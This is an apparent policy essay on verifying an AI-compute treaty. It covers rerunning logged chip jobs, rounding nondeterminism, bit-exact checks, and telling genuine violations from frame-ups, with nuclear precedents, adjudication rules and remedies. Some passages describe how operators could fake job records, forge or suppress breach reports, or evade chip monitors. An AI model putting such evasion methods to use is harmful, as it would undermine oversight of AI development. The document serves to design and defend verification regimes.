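Because chips are so hard to inspect, it is often better to check what they computed by rerunning samples of logged jobs on a trusted cluster, as in the focused investigation described earlier. The cluster needs to release only "pass" or "fail" for each job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes network-tap hashes that would keep the operator from fabricating more favorable inputs after the chip is flagged.

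Baker and colleagues say the verifier has to check both that the declared job produces the declared result and that the operator could not have produced a convincing declaration without running the job. Rerunning the job checks only the first. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues make a similar point in *DiFR* (2025) about methods that compare a model's internal calculations. An operator could write any text, feed it through the model and record the calculations, and the records would match perfectly even though the model never wrote the text.

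### Why honest results differ

Two honest runs of the same job can give different results, mainly because computers round. Suppose a chip has to calculate:

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) had two NVIDIA chips compute a sum that included 65,504 and 0.001 as part of a matrix multiplication. The correct answer was 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. If a chip adds 0.001 to 65,504 and rounds the result, the 0.001 can be lost. A language model performs billions of such sums, and a small difference can change which word it picks next. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

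The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and how the operator divides the model between chips. It also depends on batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. A customer's answer can therefore change when the server is busier, even if the request and the model are the same.

Faulty hardware is another innocent cause, as with the silent data corruption in Meta's training runs. If the cluster's result differs from the log, technicians can repeat the job on the original chip. A chip that repeats the error is probably faulty. If it now produces the correct result, the fault may be intermittent, or the log may be false.

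### Allowing for small differences

DiFR measures how far an answer departs from what the declared model should have produced. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier reruns the model with the operator's seed, more than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the method scores how much higher the verifier's model rated a different token, and averages the scores over many tokens.

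In tests with a false-positive rate of 1%, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly identify models with heavily compressed weights after 300 tokens. Compression of the working memory a model uses while it writes is subtler, and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version compares short summaries of the model's internal calculations and can detect the heavily compressed weights with only two tokens. However, the operator must save the summaries while the model runs.

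The results were weaker when honest operators used different hardware. With one of the three models, the verifier could no longer reliably detect two of the smallest changes once the honest runs included both A100 and H200 chips. One legitimate software package differed from the reference about as much as the subtler compression did. For disputed cases, a treaty should therefore require the trusted cluster to use the same type of chip and software as the original job.

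A false-positive rate of 1% also causes problems when the verifier checks many jobs. If it reruns 100 honest jobs and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. Requiring five failures before raising a concern would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3%. But in the earlier example, only five of the 200 declared jobs were false. A sample of 100 would usually include two or three of them, so the stricter rule would almost never catch the violator.

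Retesting each failed job on a fresh section of its output works better. An honest job would fail both tests once in 10,000 times, and the chance of a false finding across 100 jobs would be about 1%. As with the verdicts, this assumes that errors are independent. If the operator recorded the wrong software version, every honest job could fail both tests.

### Getting every bit to match

Recent work suggests that for inference, the verifier may not need to tolerate differences between runs. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information about how the model was run. Repeated runs on unmodified software gave identical results, even on different physical chips, when the chip type, software, model format and division of work stayed the same. The exceptions came from certain routines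 for compressed models, in which parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

To reproduce an answer exactly, the verifier needs the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, the way the operator split the model, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number for each pass through the model.

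Cankaya also built a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. On a small language model, it matched all 71 million values checked in one type of layer. Badash and colleagues did the same for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation, and their program matched the chips' results exactly in every test on three generations of NVIDIA chips. With such programs, a treaty verifier could check NVIDIA calculations without trusting an NVIDIA chip.

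The exact rounding in a chip's results can be evidence of hidden work. If an operator declares a batch of four requests but secretly runs eight, the rounding will often differ. The check is imperfect because some batch sizes produce identical results. Cankaya found no difference between batch sizes when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software makes results independent of batch size, so a treaty might have to ban it on monitored chips or find another way to verify batch size.

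Checking requires a modest amount of computation. If an operator falsifies one record in 1,000, rerunning 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified record. For a model with 100 billion active weights and records of average length, the reruns take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. One of the example site's chips could do this in less than three hours. Imitating the chips on ordinary processors is slower, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could keep up with continuous checks.

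The example treaty bans undeclared training, but Cankaya tested only inference. Training uses more routines that finish in an unpredictable order. Predictable replacements exist, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. Without them, the verifier can only check that a rerun section of training approximately matches the record, and according to Baker and colleagues, detecting a cleverly faked record is still an open research problem. Exact checks could still expose training disguised as inference if the operator had to invent results for inference it never ran.

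Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the model, might eventually replace the trusted cluster. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a fairly small model, which is far too slow for routine use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says the gap has been closing and that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

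### What the pilot projects have published

Amodo Design's pilot combines its network taps, which record traffic, with DiFR, which checks that traffic against a rerun. This is close to what an investigator would need, but Amodo gives no error rates for the set-up. It reports its memory-wiping tests in more detail and includes failures as well as estimates, such as a disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second that slowed to an average of about 160.

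Lucid Computing's test bed instead checks whether the mechanisms survive a deliberate attack. The government-funded team that attacks them, not the company, controls the test plan. That independence is valuable because a developer may not think of the attacks a hostile state would try. Amodo Design's account, which also covers Lucid's project, doesn't report which attacks have succeeded.

Neither description reports how often an honest operator would fail a full examination, from sealing the server to the final rerun. Before a treaty relies on such an examination, the parties should run it many times on some servers with known faults, some with known violations and some with neither, without telling the examiners which is which.

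### Whose equipment to trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A warhead gives off gamma rays that show what it is made of, but a full measurement could also reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed rule and shows the inspector only a green or red light. A trusted cluster that releases only "pass" or "fail" works on the same principle.

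Britain and Norway began a joint project on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state dismantling a weapon and Britain playing a non-nuclear state sending inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries also developed an information barrier together. A follow-up exercise in Britain in 2010 focused on managed access.

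Deciding who supplies the barrier is the hard part, because the host could build one that always shows green and the inspectors could build one that secretly records the measurement. Designing it together helps, but each side still has to confirm that the device in the room matches the design. The inspectors may not be able to take it home to check it afterward, because the host will worry about what the device has stored. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

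This works for a simple device with a detector and a few circuits, but much less well for a cluster of AI chips, because taking one apart would raise all the imaging problems described above.

AI verification has a big advantage over warhead verification because data can be copied exactly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the prover and verifier each provide computers they trust. Both sets rerun the same work, and the parties compare the answers before releasing a result under agreed controls. If either party rigs its computers to produce a false pass or a false failure, the other party's computers will give a different answer. Exact reproduction matters because a rounding difference between untampered computers would create a new dispute.

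The verifier's computer would handle the prover's weights, so it must never leave the sealed room with its memory or disks intact. It also needs a connection that can carry only the agreed result and that the prover can monitor. Confidential Computing could add some protection, but the AViD report says current versions offer limited defense against sophisticated physical attacks and typically can't handle the largest models at scale.

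If the two sides' computers produce different results, the verdict should be "unresolved", not "fail". The parties could then repeat the test on a third set of machines, chosen at random from equipment that neither side knew would be used.

### Questions that no present method can answer

No one can prove that a leading-edge chip contains no hidden alteration. X-ray imaging is far too slow for a whole chip, destructive analysis leaves the chip unusable, and both depend on recognizing a malicious change among billions of transistors. Finding no alteration in a sample of chips also doesn't prove that a particular chip still in use is unaltered.

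Without a reliable record, no one can recover what a chip computed once its memory is gone. At the example site, the cause of the 12 reports could therefore remain unknown even if the chips passed every physical test.

Rerunning the logged jobs can't prove that the logs are complete. Every logged job could pass even if the chips ran unlogged work in between. The verifier would have to look for that work with separate checks, such as power metering.

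An examination might find that a chip was altered without showing who altered it or whether anyone used the alteration. The operator, the factory or a foreign intelligence service could have made the change, and it might look the same under a microscope in each case.

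## Telling a violation from tampering meant to incriminate

If a laboratory found an altered chip in the silent hall, the prover could say, perhaps correctly, that someone else had altered it to make the state look guilty.

No public record describes anyone tampering with AI chips to incriminate another party. Published proposals deal mainly with provers who cheat, and some, such as Koopmanschap and Barten's, end their analysis at the detection of a violation. Any account of motives and access is therefore inferred from those proposals. But nuclear inspectors have at least twice had to judge a state's claim that incriminating uranium came from somewhere else.

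### Who could gain from a frame-up

| Who | Possible motive | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | An excuse for a pause, an inspection or sanctions | Agents at the site, or influence over a supplier |
| Third state | Turning the two powers against each other | The same, usually without inspectors of its own to help |
| Insider | Money, a grievance or political protest | A job at the site |
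| Supplier | Harm to a competitor, or orders from its government | The chips before delivery, or authority to issue updates |
| Verifier's staff | Orders from a government, or a mistake to hide | The monitoring devices, or the computers that receive verdicts |

Motive is weak evidence of who was responsible, because several of these parties may have one. Access is more informative, since a supplier could alter chips in many countries, while an insider can usually reach only one site.

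Paying whistleblowers under the treaty could give employees a motive to plant evidence. Baker and colleagues note that the rewards might tempt them to invent allegations, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms an allegation. That evidence should come from equipment the employee could not have touched.

### Forged reports, silence and planted evidence

Forging a breach report is usually the hardest way to frame someone. Every report needs a valid signature, so the forger has to steal a registered chip's private key or compromise the chip, including the software and sensors it relies on.

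Someone trying to incriminate the prover might be able to obtain the keys in its hardware. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies, including the protected components that hold keys. If the manufacturer installs the keys, the prover also has to trust it not to keep copies.

A forger who has copied a chip's key but doesn't control the chip may leave a trace, because the real chip keeps reporting. If each chip numbers and stores its verdicts, the verifier can ask for those from the hour of the alarm. A stored "compliant" verdict with the same number as the "noncompliant" one the verifier received would suggest that someone else had used the key. This works only if the operator can't write to the chip's store, since a guilty operator could otherwise create the conflict itself.

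Once the parties know that someone has stolen a key, they can revoke it to prevent further forgeries. But revocation also casts doubt on every message the chip has signed since the theft, including those that supported the prover's case.

Causing silence is much easier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that, in systems that respond automatically to a signal, faking the signal's absence often requires only jamming, while faking its presence may require forging an authenticated message. At the example site, someone who cut the hall's network connection could use up the silence allowance within hours without learning any secret. Silence can therefore justify an inquiry or a pause, but a treaty that treated it as proof of a breach would make it easy to frame a state.

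Physical sensors may be an exception. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, when a sensor detects something like radar or seismic waves, it can be easier to create a false signal than to suppress a real one. The same may be true of a power meter, which measures electricity but not what the chips do with it.

Someone can plant physical evidence, such as an altered chip or an unrecorded cable, without a key, but they have to enter the building, avoid the cameras and leave the object where inspectors will find it.

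An employee could incriminate a state without faking evidence, by starting a real, undeclared training job without the state's knowledge. The breach reports would then be true. Investigators would have to establish who ordered the job, and the treaty would need a rule for whether the state is responsible for it.

### What can separate the guilty from the framed

A framed state will deny the breach, suggest that an enemy tampered with its chips and hesitate to let foreigners into a military site. A guilty state will probably do the same, so investigators need evidence beyond the state's own statements.

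| Evidence | More likely after a real breach | More likely after a frame-up |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | They agree with the verdicts | They disagree with the verdicts |
| Custody records | No gap before the operator received the chips | A gap during transport, storage or repair |
| Power and network data | Heavy use that no declared job explains | Use that matches the declared jobs |
| Reach of the alteration | Changes only in the operator's chips | Perhaps the same change in other customers' chips |
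| First knowledge of the alarm | People at the site knew about the run | An outsider knew before the verifier did |

Independent sensors are most useful when no single person or company controls them all. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each sensor its own key, so that someone trying to frame another party would have to corrupt several systems consistently. They also describe sending each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to modify the chip unnoticed. Maintenance would still interrupt these checks, so custody records should include every repair and who was present.

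An alteration's purpose can be as informative as its reach. A violator wants chips to report compliance whatever they are doing, so it has little reason to make them report a breach that never happened. An alteration that does this suggests a frame-up, although a careful violator might install one to look framed.

Investigators can also look for the people who would have carried out the breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly listed contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Gemini. A secret run might need far fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the work, but someone still had to plan it. Tampering at the factory could leave witnesses too. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design requires several approvals, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it.

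The secretariat should record when each official learned of the alarm. If a rival government mentioned the 12 chips before the verifier received their reports, that government would have to explain how it knew. It might have arranged the alarm, but its spy might also have discovered a real training run.

### A likelihood ratio for the silent hall

Investigators can combine such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than another does:

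likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence after a secret run ÷ chance of the evidence after a frame-up

A ratio above 1 favors a secret run, and a ratio below 1 favors a frame-up. All the percentages in this example are assumed.

| Evidence | Chance after a secret run | Chance after a frame-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state denies the breach and blames an outsider | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |
| Power use before the alarm matches the declared jobs | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |
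| The 12 chips came in one delivery with a gap in its custody record | 5% | 30% | 0.17 |

Suppose the verifier initially thinks a secret run is four times as likely as a frame-up. Multiplying 4 by the three ratios gives 0.08, so a frame-up is now about 12 times as likely as a secret run. The denial barely affects this result.

If the meter had instead shown heavy power use that no declared job explained, its ratio would be 90% ÷ 20%, or 4.5. A secret run would then be about three times as likely as a frame-up, despite the gap in the custody record.

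The meter also has to be beyond the prover's control. If a violator could make the readings match its declared jobs half the time, the second ratio would rise from 0.125 to 0.625, and a frame-up would be only two and a half times as likely as a secret run.

Like the earlier calculation with repeated tests, this one assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and it leaves out hardware faults. A bad batch of chips could explain 12 false reports from one delivery about as well as tampering could, and the gap in the record might be a clerical error. The verifier may therefore be able to rule out a secret run without knowing whether anyone framed the state. That should be enough to close the case against the prover, because it would be unfair to require an innocent state to identify who framed it.

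### The uranium particles in Iran

In 2003, IAEA inspectors found traces of weapons-grade uranium on centrifuge parts at Iran's Natanz pilot plant and at the Kalaye Electric Company, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Centrifuges enrich uranium by increasing its share of the isotope uranium-235. Iran told the agency that it had never used the centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2% and that the traces came from parts it had bought on the black market.

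The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* mentioned less innocent explanations, such as secret experiments and concealed nuclear material, either imported or produced in Iran.

The IAEA could test Iran's account by examining parts from the same source. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) says the agency received centrifuge components from another member state on May 21, 2005. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005) identifies that state as Pakistan.

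The agency's laboratory finished its analysis in early August. The results tended, "on balance", to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was foreign. Radio Farda relayed a Washington Post report that particles enriched to 54% came from Pakistan's weapons program and that particles enriched to 36% came from Russian equipment that Pakistan may have bought secondhand.

This was accidental contamination rather than a frame-up, but it shows that material found in a suspect's workshop can come from elsewhere. The explanation did not fully clear Iran. Later that year, the agency was still analyzing the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones (IAEA, 2005). Iran had also failed to declare its pilot enrichment plant at Kalaye and had extensively concealed its activities.

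### The uranium at Dair Alzour

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria, that it said contained a nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors took samples there in June 2008 and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. Syria said the particles came from the missiles that destroyed the building.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) judged that there was a "low probability" that the uranium particles came from munitions used in the airstrike. The particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match what the agency would expect from uranium munitions, which normally contain depleted uranium metal. The Arms Control Association reported that the particles were uranium oxide, although a UN official said the airstrike might have oxidized them. The IAEA (2010) later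 judged it unlikely that the aircraft had dispersed the uranium.

The agency asked both governments for help. Israel replied only that it rejected the claim and "could not have been the source". Syria answered some questions but didn't grant the access to debris and equipment from the building that the agency wanted. It also declined an offer of talks and satellite images, according to the IAEA (2009).

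The uranium remained unexplained for years. In 2025 the IAEA reported finding more processed natural uranium in Syria, and the country's new government said it had no information that might explain the uranium, according to The New Arab. The government let inspectors return to take more samples.

### What made Iran's claim testable

Iran blamed specific parts that still existed, and Pakistan was willing to supply similar ones, so the agency could compare the uranium on them with the particles from Iran. Syria blamed Israeli missiles. The agency could partly test that claim, because missiles should have left a particular kind of uranium. The particles didn't match. But the agency could not do a full comparison, because Syria controlled the debris and Israel controlled the information about its munitions.

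A state that alleges a frame-up under an AI treaty should likewise have to say which component it thinks someone altered and roughly when. It should also hand over the component for examination. If it refuses, its claim should carry little weight, though the refusal would not prove that it trained a forbidden model.

Investigators would also need something to compare the component with. The parties could deposit sealed sample chips from each production batch with the secretariat, along with the approved firmware and a list of authorized updates. They should do this before any dispute, because the manufacturer may be in the accuser's country. Doing so early would also save time. In Iran's case, the comparison that supported its account came about two years after inspectors found the particles.

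### When a rival made the chips

China's dispute with Nvidia in 2025 shows how a government might respond to a breach report from foreign chips. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator claimed the chip's tracking and remote shutdown technologies gave it a backdoor vulnerability.

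In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. These were reasons to ask questions, but not evidence of a backdoor in any particular H20.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, CTV News reported. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, so trade politics may have influenced it. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

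A treaty would make this problem worse, because it would require some of the features that worried the regulator. If the example site were in China and used American chips, the 12 breach reports would be evidence against China produced by a rival's hardware. China could claim a backdoor whether or not it believed there was one, and Nvidia could not disprove the claim by testing a sample. The United States would have the same difficulty with a "compliant" verdict from a Chinese chip.

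*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may think subversion so likely that they stop relying on chip monitoring, even if nobody has tampered with it. They could then demand full visibility into the work on each other's chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off under inspection. Switching the chips off would prevent them from sending forged breach reports, but it would also stop all useful work on them.

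### Protections and their limits

One protection is to move the compliance check from the AI chip to a simpler device beside it. Baker and colleagues warn that network taps and sensors could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They recommend that both sides use the same simple, open-source design, vet it together and perhaps develop it together. The prover could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit their communications. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder for the verifier to send a hidden command to many of them at once.

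A random sample can easily miss a small frame-up. Suppose the hall has 2,000 chips, each with its own monitoring device, and someone has altered 12 of the devices. If the prover takes apart 100 devices chosen at random, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one altered device. If only one device was altered, the chance is 5%. Sampling is much better at detecting widespread tampering than tampering with a few devices, which is another reason not to accuse a state on the basis of 12 chips.

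The second protection is to install duplicate devices that the two sides designed independently. Harack and colleagues suggest this for network monitoring, where both devices would record fingerprints of the same data but only the prover's would copy the data itself. A credible third party could supply another device, and any mismatch would alert everyone.

With two devices, a mismatch reveals a fault but not which device has it. A third can identify the faulty one if it hasn't been tampered with and doesn't share a faulty component with either of the others. Duplicates don't help if an insider runs real undeclared training, because all the devices would correctly record the same traffic. Duplicates also give a saboteur more equipment to disable, so the treaty should treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

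Rerunning disputed work on both sides' computers applies the same principle to calculations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that this kind of replication, with a referee for disagreements, needs only one honest provider. However, no single party can use it to prove the result to the public.

The third protection is to require several parties to approve any remote shutdown, so that someone trying to frame a country can't turn a false alarm directly into a shutdown. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar rule, in which at least *k* of *n* parties must approve any update to the restrictions on AI hardware. With three approvers and a threshold of two, neither rival could act alone, and the third party would decide when they disagreed. With only the two rivals as approvers, a threshold of two would let the accused block a shutdown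 of its own chips, while a threshold of one would offer no protection.

The parties could also agree on a minimum set of rules that no update can override. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this a baseline ruleset and describes it as both a fallback and a bill of rights. But according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback version without the chip users' cooperation.

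Signed approvals would also help investigators, because a party can easily prove that it approved an update by showing its signature. But proving that it never signed one is much harder, and would probably require reliable evidence from every device that holds its private key. An honest supplier might therefore be unable to clear itself after a thief used its key to sign a malicious update. Approval rules also can't prevent physical sabotage, such as cutting the hall's power cable.

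## Ruling on the evidence and assigning responsibility

Investigators at the example site could find an altered chip and a gap in a custody record but reach no agreement about who was to blame. Somebody would then have to rule on the case, and the parties will find it much easier to agree on the rules before they know whose data center is involved. No institution has ever ruled on a chip verdict under a treaty, so the best guides are the founding texts of the nuclear and chemical regimes and the general law on when a state is responsible for what happens on its territory.

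### Who finds the facts and who decides

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any noncompliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35 countries on the Board of Governors. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that this process is automatic in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" at each step.

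However, the Statute sets no deadline for the Board. The Express Tribune (2026) dates the Board's latest finding against Iran to June 12, 2025. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, almost 15 months later. An AI treaty would need both steps to happen within days.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, technical staff also gather facts for a political council, but the treaty is vague about who finally decides whether a state has complied. According to Trapp, some negotiators wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the council to judge it. He infers from the voting rules that the council has this power. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues could revive the argument, because it aims to let each party verify compliance to its own satisfaction. This aim is realistic between rivals, but Washington and Beijing could then reach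 opposite rulings on the same 12 chips.

The technical staff can't use an instrument to measure whether the state broke the treaty. Trapp describes how they translate such a legal question into technical ones that bear directly on it and that they can answer using accepted methods with known margins of error. For the silent hall, they could ask whether the 12 chips ran approved firmware, whether rerunning the declared jobs gives the same results, and whether the hall used more power than those jobs needed.

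The parties should also decide in advance whether the staff may say who is responsible for a violation. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to have the secretariat investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its team later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Some members argued that the new mandate in effect amended the convention. Two earlier teams in Syria worked without terms of reference negotiated by the members, which Trapp says left them open to accusations of bias.

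### How many votes a finding needs

| | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of 35 | Executive council of 41 | Executive council, at first the United States and China |
| Votes for a finding | Majority of those present and voting | Two-thirds of all members (28) | Consensus |
| Who can suspend a member's rights | General Conference, by two-thirds of those voting, for persistent violations | Conference of all members, by two-thirds of those voting if consensus fails | Not specified |

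These differences can decide a case. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the Board's September 2026 resolution on Iran passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The chemical convention's rule counts all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under that rule, a board of 35 would have needed 24 votes, and the resolution would have failed by one.

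Neither rule would work in a council of two. A better option is to let a separate panel establish the facts and leave only the penalties to the council. Suppose the panel has two American experts, two Chinese experts and three from other countries whom both powers approved before any dispute, and it needs five votes to establish a fact. The accused's two experts could not block a finding alone, and the accuser's two would need all three neutral experts unless one of the accused's experts voted with them. The accused could still veto sanctions, but it could not stop the panel from publishing its conclusions. The weakness is that both governments would put pressure on the neutral experts.

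### Who has to prove what

An innocent state usually can't prove that a chip never ran a forbidden job. Nuclear inspectors have trouble proving a violation, because they are unlikely to find an actual bomb. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets the IAEA's Board act when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. A state that has failed to declare nuclear material must show that the failure was unrelated to diversion.

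Carlson also says that international fact-finders usually apply the balance of probabilities, meaning that a breach must be more likely than not. The Board can't treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion. In a case like the silent hall, this test would give a different answer from a test of whether the verifier can rule out a breach. The earlier example put the chance of a breach at 21% after an alarm and one failed test, so the verifier could not rule one out, but an innocent explanation was almost four times as likely.

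Copying the nuclear wording would be dangerous for AI, because a blackout that wiped the chips' memory could put an honest operator in breach.

Dividing the burden of proof would be fairer. The verifier would first show that the alarm was genuine and that no ordinary fault explained it. The state would then have to produce the logs, power readings and other records that only it holds. If it did, the verifier would still have to prove the breach. If the state withheld records, or destroyed ones it had a duty to keep, the council could count that against the state.

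An outright refusal is simpler to judge. Carlson argues that a state commits a material breach when it prevents inspectors from doing their work, so the Board doesn't also need to find diversion. The 2026 report on Iran came after Iran had restricted access to most of its 22 nuclear sites for more than a year, according to FDD (2026). Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the resolution called for steps to assure "the non-diversion of nuclear material", a demand that does not require proof that Iran was building a bomb.

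A government could use secret intelligence to prompt an inquiry, but the panel should base its findings only on evidence that the accused has seen and had a chance to answer.

### Stronger evidence for harsher remedies

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. Whether it is high enough depends on what happens next. O'Neill's rule for when to accuse another government, described earlier, also works for each remedy separately:

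minimum probability of a breach = harm if innocent ÷ (harm if innocent + benefit if guilty)

The harm is what the remedy would cost everyone if the state had done nothing wrong. The benefit is what the remedy would achieve, after its costs, if the state were guilty. In this example, the harm of the pause is based on the rent assumed earlier, and the harm of giving up chips is based on their 2025 price. All the other figures are invented.

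| Remedy | Harm if innocent | Benefit if guilty | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day pause of the hall | $0.43 million | $100 million | 0.4% |
| 12 weeks of extra monitoring | $5 million | $50 million | 9% |
| Giving up the hall's 2,000 chips | $63 million | $60 million | 51% |
| A year of trade sanctions | $3 billion | $1 billion | 75% |
| Military strike on the site | $50 billion | $1 billion | 98% |

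In the earlier example, an alarm alone meant a 1.5% chance of a breach, which is enough for the pause but nothing more. One failed test raised the chance to 21%, enough for extra monitoring. Two independent failed tests raised it to 83%, which would justify sanctions but not a strike. If the two tests shared a flaw, the chance was only 19%, so the state should face nothing worse than extra monitoring.

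The council should count only the benefit each remedy adds beyond the milder ones. If monitoring and the loss of the chips would already achieve half of what sanctions could, the benefit of sanctions falls to $500 million and the minimum probability rises to 86%, so two failed tests would no longer be enough to justify sanctions.

Governments would not agree on such figures in the middle of a dispute, because whoever estimates the harm and the benefit effectively decides the case. The treaty should instead state the standard of proof for each remedy in words. It could require reasonable grounds for extra monitoring, proof that a breach is more likely than not before a state loses chips, and clear and convincing evidence for sanctions. A formal finding of a breach should also require clear and convincing evidence, even though Carlson's balance of probabilities is more common. If the council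 condemned states whenever the chance of a breach was 51%, nearly half of those it condemned would be innocent.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a missed deadline can also justify harsher measures. Article XII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, lets the members suspend a state's rights if it fails to correct a problem by the council's deadline. A missed deadline is much easier to prove than the original offense. In the most serious cases, the members can also take the matter to the United Nations. An AI treaty could use the same sequence, as long as an innocent state can do what the council asks.

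### When the evidence settles nothing

If the council can only condemn or acquit, it will sometimes have to claim more certainty than it has. The IAEA Board has taken a middle course at least twice, with South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008. Both countries had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country noncompliant. Carlson mentions poor training and insufficiently independent regulators as problems in both cases.

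Those were breaches without proof of a weapons purpose. At the silent hall, the council might not know whether there was a breach. In that case, it should say that it could not establish the cause of the alarm and makes no finding against the state, and it should publish a list of the tests and their results. It should not add that suspicion remains, because a rival would cite that as a finding of guilt.

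Extra monitoring should last long enough to find a continuing violation, and then end. Suppose the hall runs 100 declared jobs a week, one in 40 of the declarations hides a secret run, and the verifier reruns samples from ten random jobs each week:

chance of finding a false declaration = 1 − (39 ÷ 40)^(10 × weeks)

The chance is 22% after one week, 64% after four and 95% after 12. The reruns would take only 75 minutes a week on the trusted cluster described earlier. Monitoring beyond 12 weeks would reveal little more, so the council should extend it only if new evidence appears.

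A violator could stop work until the monitoring ends, but that would still delay its project by 12 weeks. The secretariat could also reserve a few unannounced weeks of monitoring for the following year.

### Clearing a wrongly accused state

Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspension lasts until the state takes the action needed to comply. This makes sense for a state that broke the rules, but a state wrongly found in violation has nothing to correct. The IAEA's Statute has no procedure for withdrawing a mistaken finding. If an AI treaty's council decides by consensus, the accusing state could keep a penalty in place by blocking its removal. Every penalty should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the council votes to renew it.

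The state also needs a way to reopen the case. Months after a ruling, engineers in another country might discover that the same firmware reports permitted work as a breach. People who did not make the original finding should then review it.

An international court is an unlikely place for that review. The IAEA's Statute refers disputes about its meaning or application to the International Court of Justice unless the parties settle them or agree on another method. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, disputes go to the court only if both sides consent, and Trapp writes that states can't use the convention's dispute procedure to get around its rules on noncompliance. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general compulsory jurisdiction, so a standing review panel is more realistic.

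Once the council clears a state, it should announce the decision as publicly as it announced the accusation. The secretariat should return any chips it holds, destroy its copies of the state's data with both sides watching, and restore the chip-hours deducted from the silence allowance. The common fund proposed earlier could pay for the pause.

The accuser should pay costs only if it acted in bad faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach to challenge inspections, letting its Executive Council consider whether a state that abused the procedure should bear some of the cost. Charging governments for honest mistakes would discourage them from raising reasonable concerns.

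### When a company or an official acted alone

A secret run at the example site might be the work of a company, a cloud customer or an official who disobeyed orders. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. The table applies them to AI.

| Who ran the undeclared job | Is it the state's own act? |
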